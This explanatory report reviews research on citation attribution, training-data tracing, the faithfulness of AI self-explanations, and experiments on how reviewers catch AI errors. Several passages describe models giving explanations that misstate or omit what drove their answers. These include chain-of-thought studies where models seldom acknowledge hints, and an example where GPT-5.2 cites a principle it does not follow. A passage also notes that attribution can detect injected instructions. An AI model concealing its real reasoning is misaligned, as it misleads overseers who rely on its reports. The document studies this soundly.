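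A model may draw on both the cited document and its memory for the same claim. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) studied long reports by two Llama models. Researchers associate attention heads with reading the input and feed-forward layers with recalling what the model learned in training. Feed-forward activity was stronger when the models cited correctly, the opposite of what we would expect if bad citations came from relying too much on memory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model may use its stored knowledge to confirm what it reads.

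### Removing passages from the input

Another approach measures influence without examining the model's internal parts. Researchers delete a passage from the input and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer. *Leave-one-out* scoring does this for each passage in turn. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score for passage *i* as

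$$s_i = \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all passages}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{all passages except } i).$$

If deleting a passage lowers the probability of the answer from 0.9 to 0.09, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02.

Deleting passages one at a time takes one extra run of the model per passage, which is a lot of computation for long inputs. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) instead deletes random combinations of sentences and fits a linear equation, with one weight per sentence, that predicts the effect on the answer. In one example, a model answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 random deletions were enough to identify two sentences as mainly responsible for the answer.

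A removal test can find a source that the model misread. Suppose a model reads that predation "on artificial nests" fell to 22% and writes that predation of capercaillie nests fell to 22%. A search for supporting passages might find nothing, but a removal test should identify the misread sentence. Removal tests can also find hidden instructions that an attacker has inserted into a document. In tests of two kinds of attack, ContextCite ranked the inserted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

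A high score shows that the passage made the model more likely to write those words, though the words may still misrepresent the passage. A low score is harder to interpret. If the input contains both the capercaillie article and the underlying study, deleting either one leaves the "22%" in the other, so neither may seem to matter. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes this problem in long documents. A score can also be low because the model learned the fact in training and can answer without the passage.

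*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing documents can distinguish claims a model took from them from claims it took from memory. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen document-based claim above a randomly chosen memory-based one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 on six models, and deleting all the documents at once scored between 0.62 and 0.75. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested.

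These results don't contradict those of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who found that ContextCite's scores are good at predicting the effect of deleting sentences. But a model can use a document even when it could have given the same answer without it, so the effect of deleting the document doesn't reliably show whether the model used it.

Turning scores into labels can add further errors. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* converts the positive scores into shares of their total and labels a passage as a source if its share is at least average. Under this rule, at least one passage is labeled a source whenever any score is positive. If four of five passages score zero and the fifth scores 0.001, the fifth gets 100% of the total and is labeled a source, even though deleting it makes almost no difference.

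### Searching the training data

When an answer seems to come from memory, a reviewer might want to see the training text behind it. Few companies publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that takes about 4.5 seconds to search all 4.6 trillion tokens of this data for exact matches with a model's answer.

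The search is fast because the developers sort the training text in advance, much as a dictionary sorts words. For each starting point in the answer, the tool finds the longest run of words that also occurs in the training data. It keeps the runs that are long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by similarity to the whole conversation. In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool highlighted the phrase and showed training documents that contained it, often with a link to the original web page.

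A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the fact from hundreds of other pages that worded it differently. A match also does not show that the claim is true. If the training data included the 2025 capercaillie paper, a model could write "an 83% reduction in pine marten predation" and get an exact match, even though the statement is false. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes, supporting evidence or citations. They suggest using the tool for fact-checking, but the reader then has to open the document and judge its context and reliability.

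The direct way to test whether a document caused an answer is to retrain the model without that document and compare the two versions. This is far too expensive for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect mathematically from how each document would change the model's parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters. Keyword search was better than the influence estimates at finding documents that state a given fact, and some of the documents that influenced the model's predictions did not state the fact. The documents that influenced predictions and those that stated the fact overlapped more as models improved, so a future tool might find documents that both state a fact and led the model to learn it.

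### Does a reviewer need the causal history?

Wallat and colleagues argue that unfaithful citations create misplaced trust, especially in law and medicine, where sources are hard to read. If readers knew a model had used the documents it cites, they could judge the answer by the credibility of those documents. Van Dort and Heuss add that the people who depend most on AI for information are often the least able to check a technical source. Wallat and colleagues suggest that when a statement comes from training, the system should either omit the citation or name "model memory" as the source. They have not tested how unfaithful citations affect readers and call for user studies.

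Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, argue that people need different kinds of sources for different tasks. A corroborative source supports a claim, while a contributive source helped cause the model to make it. They classify question answering and fact-checking as tasks that need only corroborative sources, which don't have to be in the training data. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) also emphasizes support. It argues that research agents should link every key claim to specific evidence and record how the two are related, because a log of an agent's actions often doesn't show which source supports which claim.

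Worledge and colleagues are right when the reviewer can read and understand the cited passage. If someone writes from memory that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and then finds an atlas to cite, the atlas is still a good reference. The planting experiments don't undermine this, because the planted documents did not support the claims. A reviewer who opened the Nixon passage would reject it at once. Khan and Bhuyan worry that finding the claim's wording in the cited passage would reassure a reader, but "Heath Ledger plays the" at the end of a cartoon's plot summary should reassure only someone who is skimming.

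Wallat and colleagues have a stronger case when readers cannot judge the passage themselves. A patient may see a citation to a respected medical journal and assume the answer reflects the journal's findings. That assumption is unfounded if the model cited the article only because it mentions the same drug. But knowing that the model used the article would help only a little, because models misread sources. For example, Google's system named the wrong river near Goldsboro even though it apparently drew on the right tourism website. The patient mainly needs someone competent to check whether the article supports the answer.

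How the model reached its answer also matters when the evidence is divided. If half the studies of a treatment find a benefit and half do not, a model that starts with an answer can find real support for either conclusion. A reviewer who reads only the cited study will find nothing wrong with it. Evidence that the model chose its answer first would be a good reason to be suspicious, but the reviewer would still have to look for studies that disagree with the cited one.

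People who have to correct or account for a system's behavior need to know what caused it. Suppose a developer learns that the 83% figure is wrong and replaces the paper in the system's document collection with a corrected copy. If the model took the figure from the retrieved paper, its answers should improve. If it learned the figure in training, it may keep writing 83% and cite the corrected paper, which no longer supports it. Running the model without the paper beforehand would help the developer tell where the figure came from.

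Worledge and colleagues list other tasks that depend on knowing which sources influenced an output, such as paying authors whose work shaped it and confirming that a model no longer relies on personal data that someone asked its developer to delete. Some tasks need both sources that support the output and sources that influenced it. A lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract needs local laws that support the terms, and may also want to know whether any clauses came from contracts written for another state.

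## Can an explanation of how a model worked show that its claim is true?

Knowing that a model took the 83% figure from a particular paper helps a developer correct the system, but it does not show that the figure is right. Many researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, have hoped that people who understand how a system reached an answer will judge the answer better. Critics reply that an account of the system's reasoning is evidence about the system, but a person judging the answer needs evidence about its subject.

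### From process to truth

The critics' argument runs as follows.

1. A process explanation is about a model, and it is accurate if it matches what the model did.
2. A factual claim is usually about something else, such as birds in Scotland, and it is true if it matches the facts about them.
3. A model can rely on false information, and a process explanation can describe this accurately.
4. Therefore an accurate explanation can accompany a false claim, and its accuracy alone does not show that the claim is true.

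A process explanation is about the model, because faithfulness is usually defined as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) and Herrera both use this definition. Some factual claims are also about the model, however. If a chatbot writes "I searched three medical websites", a record of its searches is the best evidence for that claim. The chatbots that repeated Germain's hot-dog ranking show that models can rely on false information.

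The argument is sound, but it shows only that an explanation's faithfulness to the model's process does not prove the claim. Information about that process may still count as evidence. A jury would want to know that a witness saw a robbery from 200 meters away in fog, even though this does not settle what happened. An explanation might also contain something that proves the claim, such as a calculation, whether or not the model used it.

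### Explanations as certificates

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps someone decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to this. They judge success by complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

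They compare useful explanations to solutions of problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Suppose a network has 30 points, some joined by lines, and the task is to color the points with three colors so that no line joins two points of the same color. There are 3³⁰ possible colorings, or about 206 trillion, but a reader can confirm that a proposed coloring works by checking each line once. Computer scientists call such a solution a certificate.

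Similarly, suppose an AI system reports that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit, and highlights the route. A person can check the claim by following the line to see whether it crosses a wall, without knowing how the system found the route. If the route weren't highlighted, they would have to solve the maze themselves or trust the answer.

Fok and Weld contrast this with a movie review that opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the movie terrible. An AI system wrongly labels the review positive and highlights the phrases that most influenced the label. Even if the highlights are perfectly faithful, a reader cannot tell from them whether the label is right. To check it, they have to read the rest of the review, which means doing the whole task themselves.

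Highlighting can help reviewers verify a claim. In another of their examples, a system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that names the city. Reading that sentence is enough to verify the answer, but only because the source is trusted, since a source can support a false claim.

A certificate can often confirm that something exists but not rule it out. If a highlighted route crosses a wall, the system's route is wrong, but another route may exist. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the system must report which exit has the shortest route. They predict that showing a route to the recommended exit would not help people much, but that showing the shortest routes to all three would. Readers could then compare the three lengths, but they still could not easily confirm that each route was the shortest possible. Similarly,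 with factual claims, a single passage can confirm that someone has tested predator feeding on artificial nests, but no single passage can confirm that only one team has. To check words such as "first", "only" or "no evidence", a reviewer needs a record of a thorough search.

An AI that is usually wrong can still be useful if people can easily verify its answers. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly but whose explanations always reveal whether it is right. Someone who is 80% accurate alone could accept the AI's correct answers, classify the other images unaided, and reach an accuracy of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Someone who is 50% accurate alone would reach 55%.

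Whether an explanation works as a certificate also depends on the reader. Psychologists who study group problem-solving have found that a group can solve a puzzle if one member has the right answer, provided the others know enough to recognize a correct solution. Similarly, a statistical derivation is a certificate only for people who can follow it.

### Twenty-nine comparisons

To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from 25 papers in which people made decisions with AI advice and explanations. For each comparison, they record whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the human-AI team achieved complementary performance.

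| Explanation enables verification? | Complementary performance | Unclear | No complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 3 | 21 |

In the three unclear comparisons, the team did better than either the person or the AI alone, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores, so the explanations may have contributed nothing. The five successes involved trivia questions, questions answered from Wikipedia, mazes, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. The failures included predicting whether defendants would reoffend, identifying fake reviews and estimating apartment prices.

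The two judgments match perfectly. If the five "yes" labels had been assigned at random among the 26 clear comparisons, the chance of picking out exactly the five successes would have been 1 in 65,780. But this means little if the person assigning the labels already knew the results. Fok and Weld do not describe a procedure for deciding which explanations enabled verification or mention raters who were unaware of the outcomes.

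Some of the labels are debatable. A study led by Alicia Parrish and another led by Samuel Bowman both used multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld classify Parrish's written explanations as not enabling verification and Bowman's interactive ones as enabling it. Asking follow-up questions might well make an answer easier to check, but a reader who knew only the designs could reasonably have given both studies the same label. Fok and Weld also put written explanations of logic questions in the "no" row, although readers might expect to be able to check each step of such an explanation.

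The table of 29 studies also leaves out an awkward case, a 2023 study by Valerie Chen and colleagues. Fok and Weld cite it in the text as evidence that explanations can produce complementary performance by revealing an AI's errors.

Complementary performance is also a demanding standard. A team that does worse than the AI alone fails it, even if the explanation helped people catch more errors. The explanations in the table's "no" row may therefore still have helped some people find mistakes. The theory is convincing for mazes and simple factual questions, where it is easy to see why the explanation works. A fair test of the general claim would have raters judge each explanation before the experiment, and the maze with three exits would be a good place to start.

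### Signs of a guess

Information about how a model produced an answer can be evidence of how reliable the answer is. Suppose 90% of a system's answers are right, and records of its computation indicate guessing in 40% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. In 1,000 answers, the records would flag 40 wrong answers and 90 right ones. A flagged answer would be wrong 31% of the time, compared with 7% for an unflagged one. A reviewer with limited time should start with the flagged answers, even though most of them are right.

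Some evidence suggests that such signs exist. Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small programs called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations partway through this text. The model backtracked or reconsidered almost only in responses where the probes' predictions also shifted substantially, so backtracking seems to reflect real uncertainty. But the probes predicted the model's final answer whether or not it was correct, and a model can be certain of a wrong answer.

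Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can sometimes expose a serious flaw. If a system diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but highlights something outside the lung, a doctor should be concerned. They give two reasons why this rarely improves decisions. First, a system often makes a mistake for a reason that seems sensible, as with the movie review, so the explanation raises no suspicion. Second, a system can be right for a bad reason. The patient may still have cancer, so the doctor has to read the scan from scratch. The explanation usefully shows the doctor where to look more carefully, but it doesn't save any of the work of finding the answer.

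### When reasons are part of the answer

In law, the truth of an answer seems harder to separate from the process that produced it. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, argues that lawyers cannot verify a model's answer without understanding how the model arrived at it. Many legal questions have several defensible answers, so there may be no single correct answer to compare with the output. Mik quotes the researcher Reuben Binns, who writes that what matters in such cases is "getting to any decision in the right way". A lawyer may find a conclusion baffling at first but accept it after reading the argument.

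Mik thinks lawyers need the reasoning behind an answer and the sources it relies on, not a description of the network's calculations, which would be meaningless to them. But a lawyer can assess an argument and look up its sources without knowing whether they influenced the model. If a model reached its conclusion by imitating similar contracts and then produced a sound argument from the relevant statute, the argument would be just as good. This part of Mik's case therefore supports giving reasons, whether or not they reflect how the model reached its conclusion.

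Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the system to make a decision about a person. Suppose a benefits office rejects an application because of the applicant's ethnicity and then generates lawful-sounding reasons. The reasons might be sound, but the decision would still be unlawful because of how the office reached it. Here the disputed claim is about the process, so an accurate account of the process is direct evidence.

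Legal documents also contain many ordinary factual claims, such as that a particular case exists or that a statute sets a 30-day deadline. A lawyer can check these in a legal database, and an explanation of how the model produced them can't replace that check.

### Proofs and calculations

Suppose a model claims that 8,051 is not a prime number because 83 × 97 = 8,051. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication. The claim is equally certain whether the model found the factors by trying one number after another, reproduced them from a textbook or guessed them.

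Readers can check a formal proof without trusting the model that wrote it or understanding how the model found it. Every line is either an assumption or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, and a program called a proof checker tests each step. If the proof passes, the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Readers still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the claim in ordinary language, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of a different statement.

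For claims about the world, the weak point is usually an assumption, such as the 83% used to estimate that 141 nests were saved. A calculation can show that the estimate follows from the data, but confirming the data requires observations of nests.

Qing Lyu and colleagues developed Faithful CoT, a method in which a model translates a question into program code and ordinary software runs the code to get the answer. The code faithfully explains how the system got from the translated question to the answer, and a reader can rerun it. The translation can still be wrong, for instance if the model divides a fall in predation by the final rate instead of the initial one. Young (2026) also points out in *Lie to Me* that the method does not extend to open-ended reasoning, which nobody can translate into code.

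### Asking the model to explain itself

Most people who want an explanation ask the model for one. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the model generates this explanation the same way it generates the answer, without looking up its parameters, its training data or a record of its earlier computation, so the reply does not explain the model's process. Asking for both in the same message may change both texts, but it does not give the explanation a better basis. Sarkar concludes that self-explanations are "outputs like any other" and proposes calling them "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe.

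Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real. ChatGPT said yes and added that the case was in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The lawyer had used one output to verify another, when a search of either database would have shown that the case was invented. Mik describes a related problem where models support a wrong answer with a wrong explanation, even though they can identify the same explanation as incorrect when it is presented alone.

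Sarkar is right that a self-explanation has no special authority. A reader should treat each statement in it as a new claim that may need checking. Sarkar's further conclusion, that self-explanations cannot reflect the process, depends on the doubtful premise that a model has no access to information about its earlier computation. A model writing an explanation can use its attention heads to draw on activations from when it read the question and wrote the answer. Experiments are needed to determine whether this makes its explanations accurate.

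### Do self-explanations match the model's behavior?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether self-explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its judgment. A second model then predicted how the first would judge a slightly different patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. Their score is the share of the second model's errors that the explanation removes:

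$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of every 30 errors and scores 30%. The 18 models in the study scored between 11% and 37%. This is good evidence that self-explanations have some connection to a model's behavior.

However, explanations from other models provided much of the same benefit. When the researchers replaced the self-explanations with explanations by other models that had given the same answer, the average scores for the five model families were still between 28% and 33%. Self-explanations scored about two to four percentage points higher. They do seem to contain some information about the model that other models' explanations lack, but it accounts for a small part of the total benefit.

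Between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five models making predictions got the answer wrong after reading them. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight, killing four men, or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

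The scores also measure how faithfully an explanation describes the model's reasoning, not whether the model's claim is true. A model that diagnosed heart disease in every man over 50, and stated that rule each time, could get a perfect score even though many of its diagnoses would be wrong.

Other researchers test chains of thought by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a user's suggested answer. If the model changes its answer to match the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young repeated the test in 2026 with 12 models whose weights are publicly available, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

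The rates depend heavily on the hint and the scoring method. In Young's test, models acknowledged consistency hints only 35.5% of the time. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. In a separate study of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The higher rates in 2026 are therefore weak evidence that models in general have become more faithful.

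People who read only the final answer may learn much less than these rates suggest. Young found keywords acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the information, although answers may also omit it because they are shorter. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly found that reasoning influenced the answers that followed it, but that models asked afterwards to explain their answers usually gave unrelated reasons.

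Written reasoning may be least informative for the claims that reviewers most often have to check. Boppana and colleagues compared exam questions that mainly require recall with difficult science questions that require several steps. On the recall questions, their probes could identify the model's final answer long before the written reasoning revealed it, and stopping the models early cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On the science questions, stopping early cut only 30%, and for DeepSeek-R1, the written reasoning and the probes' predictions developed almost in step. Claims about dates, names and published figures are more like the recall questions, so the reasoning written before them may have had little to do with how the model produced them.

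Developers could probably make models' explanations more faithful through training. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, made self-explanations more faithful on three classification tasks and found some signs of improvement on tasks outside the training. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) proposes using tests of faithfulness as training goals for chains of thought. Users currently have little evidence of how faithful a model's explanations are, because no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026).

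### Arguments to check

Because faithfulness is so hard to establish, *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) proposes also judging self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. It recommends treating the explanations as arguments for a person to evaluate. For example, a medical system could present the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor.

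Sarkar similarly argues that when an AI system writes a spreadsheet formula, users need an explanation of what the formula does far more than an account of how the model came up with it. They can test an explanation of what the formula does by trying it on a few rows.

Herrewijnen and colleagues are less consistent about whether an explanation has to be faithful to be useful. They describe self-explanations as "questionably faithful, and yet highly actionable", but also write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Both statements can be right if they apply to different uses. If a developer changes a hiring model because its explanation lists applicants' education as a factor, the model needs to have actually used education. But a doctor who reads in an explanation that a patient's blood test contradicts a diagnosis can check the test result, whether or not the model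 used it.

This defense works only if the reader can check the argument. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that people often find self-explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong. A patient who reads the same medical argument without access to the test results, or without the training to interpret them, can be persuaded by it but has no way to check it. The researchers suggest experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, but they have not run any.

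### Four test cases

The difference between explaining a process and verifying an answer is clearest in cases where the two come apart.

| Case | Example | Does the explanation match the process? | Can a reader confirm the answer from it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful and false | Highlights show that praise for the special effects led a model to label a hostile review positive | Yes | No |
| Unfaithful but checkable | A model gives 83 × 97 = 8,051 and falsely claims to have tried every smaller factor first | No | Yes |
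| Lucky guess | A model picks the right one of four options, and its activations show no preference among them | Yes | No |
| Reliable but opaque | A system that is right 99.999% of the time gives no explanation | No explanation | No |

Judging explanations only by their faithfulness would wrongly lead someone to trust the highlights and doubt the factors. Fok and Weld's theory handles both cases well. They compare an unfaithful but checkable explanation to the justification a person works out after solving a problem by intuition. If the justification holds up, it doesn't matter that it came afterwards. The highlights still have some value, since a reader who noticed that they all came from the opening lines might decide to read the ending.

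Learning that a model guessed should make a reader less confident in its answer, even if the answer happens to be true. A guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so the reader should stop relying on the answer and look for a source that can establish it. By focusing on verification, Fok and Weld undervalue knowing when to check, which matters a great deal to a reviewer who can check only a few of the claims in a long report.

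People can have good reason to accept an answer from a reliable but opaque system without either kind of explanation. Fok and Weld imagine someone who is right 60% of the time deciding whether to follow a system that is right 99.999% of the time. The person should follow the system, and that decision would be sensible even if the answer turned out to be wrong. But a person who always follows the system will not catch any of its mistakes.

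Testers also have to establish the system's record by checking its answers against sources, measurements or proofs. To be 95% confident that the system makes fewer than one error in 100,000 answers, they would need to check about 300,000 answers and find no errors. That record applies only to questions like the ones they tested. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works well but can fail in snow. Experienced photographers know this and set the exposure themselves there.

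## Do reviewers catch more errors with source passages or with AI explanations?

In the most direct comparison, people who read passages from the source caught about twice as many errors in AI answers as people who read an AI explanation. Other experiments found that explanations did no detectable harm, or even helped, when readers had something to check them against. In everyday searching, however, most people never open the source.

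### A justification presented as a check

Irons and colleagues recruited 162 members of the US public through the recruitment site Prolific. Each person judged 15 short AI answers, five about each of three news articles on threatened animals. The answers covered the study's location, its technology, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The model had answered every question correctly, so the team told it to write "plausible but incorrect" alternatives. For the capercaillie article, these placed the study in Alberta, Canada, and included a made-up 70% drop in predator sightings.

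Each participant had only one kind of help. One group of 54 could read and search the full article. Another 54 saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer. The remaining 54 read an explanation by GPT-OSS:20B, which had also produced the answers.

| Average result | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Acceptance rate | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
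| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Confidence in own judgment (1–5) | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

People with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, though only 70% were right. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so someone who looked only at accuracy and speed might still choose the explanations.

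### How average accuracy hid the missed errors

Accuracy and acceptance together are enough to estimate the error detection rate, *d*. As before, *r* is the share of right answers that people wrongly reject, so

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.7(1-r) + 0.3d, \qquad \text{acceptance} = 0.7(1-r) + 0.3(1-d).$$

Subtracting one from the other removes *r*:

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{acceptance} = 0.6d - 0.3.$$

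For the explanation group, the difference is 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, which gives *d* ≈ 0.40. Repeating the calculation for the other groups and then solving for *r* gives these estimates.

| Calculated from the averages | Full article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers wrongly rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

Irons and colleagues plot the detection rates, and their statistical tests support this order. People given explanations caught significantly fewer errors than people given the full article or the passages, and the gap was wider between explanations and passages.

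Average accuracy did not show this difference because the groups made opposite mistakes. Out of 100 answers, people with explanations would miss about 18 errors and wrongly reject one right answer. People with passages would miss about 6 errors and wrongly reject 11 right answers. The totals, 19 and 17, are similar, but missed errors do more harm because they stay in the dataset, while a reviewer who rejects a right answer wastes some time looking it up again.

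If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had kept the same habits, the explanation group would have been the most accurate, at 92%, followed by people with the full article at 89% and people with passages at 84%. But about 6% of the answers that the explanation group accepted would have been wrong, compared with about 3% for each of the other groups.

Explanations also lose their speed advantage if the aim is to find errors. If 30% of the answers are wrong, a reviewer working at the speeds in the table would catch about 26 errors an hour with passages and about 17 with either explanations or the full article. These figures are approximate because the times cover only correct judgments.

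### Why the explanations did so badly

In this experiment, Irons and colleagues told participants that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The explanations actually came from the same model that had produced the answers. It was instructed to "justify why this answer is appropriate", although it sometimes objected to a wrong answer anyway. Participants therefore had good reason to treat the text as an independent opinion when it was not.

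The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people mistake a justification of an answer for a check of it. Users could easily create the same situation by asking a chatbot why its answer is right. The experiment used GPT-OSS:20B, a small model running with little reasoning, and the results don't show how people would do with a strong model that tried to find errors.

Irons and colleagues relate their result to earlier research on automation, which found that machines that gather information tend to improve people's work, whereas machines that recommend a decision can make people less likely to notice errors. The passages only gathered information, while the explanations recommended a verdict. People with explanations also had more trust in the AI that had written the answers, even though they trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the passages or the article. They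 were about as confident as everyone else, so they apparently did not realize how many errors they were missing.

In an analysis that Irons and colleagues describe as exploratory, accuracy also depended on the kind of answer. For short answers, such as the study's location, the three groups were about equally accurate. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. They also scored higher than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Three paragraphs may not cover everything in a summary, and a reader who finds support for only half of it may reject a correct answer.

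The longest answers in the study were only a sentence or two. At the measured speeds, checking a report with 100 claims would take about 55 minutes with passages and 76 minutes with full articles. Real reports would probably take longer to check, since their claims come from many documents and reviewers get tired.

### Explanations beside the evidence

An explanation may do less harm when the reader can compare it with the evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues tested this in *Show me the evidence* (2026) with 208 people, also from Prolific. Participants saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI system labeled each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Half the labels were wrong. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each label on the same screen.

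About a third of the participants also read an explanation of the label, another third read an explanation of why the system was certain or uncertain, and the rest read no explanation. For each claim, participants chose between using the AI's label and doing more research.

| Labels that participants used | Explanation of the label | Explanation of the certainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
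| When the label was right | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| When the label was wrong | 39% | 32% | 36% |

Warren and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the groups, and therefore no sign that explanations increased overreliance. A rough calculation from the number of judgments gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points for each comparison, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

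Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than anything else on the screen. Explanations replaced some of this reading. Among participants without an explanation, 83% opened both documents for every claim, compared with 55% to 57% of those with one. Those who read less were not noticeably worse at avoiding wrong labels. The explanations included quotes from the documents, so they may have helped participants find the relevant passages. For the windmill claim, one included a line that a turbine at a good site could repay the energy "in three years or less". One participant wrote that the explanations sometimes revealed errors in the AI's logic.

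Warren and colleagues caution that selective quotation could make such explanations highly persuasive, especially with longer documents. They had also removed the names of the sources, and some participants guessed at reliability from the writing style or the presence of statistics, which an unreliable source can easily supply.

The choice between using a label and doing more research is also an imperfect measure of error detection. Participants declined 64% of the wrong labels but 27% of the right ones, and they could decline a label without believing it was wrong. The researchers adopted this choice after early trials in which they asked people whether each claim was true. Those people focused on the documents and paid little attention to the AI, which suggests that readers with good evidence may not need a verdict.

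### Links, explanations and contradictions

In both of these experiments, everyone had some help. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested answers with no help, with links, with explanations, and with both. Their 308 participants answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta, an AI system the researchers invented for the experiment, gave a wrong answer half the time. ChatGPT wrote the explanations, and the links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate web pages.

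Because each question had only two possible answers, anyone who disagreed with a wrong answer had caught the error.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 22% |
| Explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Links | 73% | 32% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 23% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Links increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. In this experiment, a paragraph of explanation with links, which many chatbots now provide, raised acceptance of right answers by 13 percentage points but left error detection almost the same as with no help.

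The detection rates are low partly because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what people already believed. With links alone, the best format overall, participants answered only about 53% of the questions correctly, little better than chance. The comparison between formats is more useful than the rates themselves.

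Some explanations did help people catch errors, because they contradicted the answer. For example, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share only about half. People caught 30% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 17% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had such contradictions, so other features of those questions may explain some of the difference. Kim and colleagues also note that contradictions may go unnoticed in long or technical answers.

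### When do explanations help?

The three experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared explanations with different alternatives.

| Experiment | Evidence available with the explanation | Wrong answers accepted without it | Wrong answers accepted with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | None | 19% with passages; 26% with the article | 60% |
| Warren and colleagues | Two documents on the same screen | 36% | 32–39% |
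| Kim and colleagues, no links | None | 78% | 83% |
| Kim and colleagues, with links | Three outside web pages | 68% | 77% |

When Irons and colleagues replaced the evidence with an explanation, error detection fell sharply. Warren and colleagues added explanations to evidence that nearly everyone read, and detection changed little. Kim and colleagues added explanations to links that most people ignored, and people missed more errors. These results suggest that explanations are safest when they lead readers to the evidence and most dangerous when they replace it. But the experiments also used different models, tasks and error rates, so nobody has tested this pattern directly.

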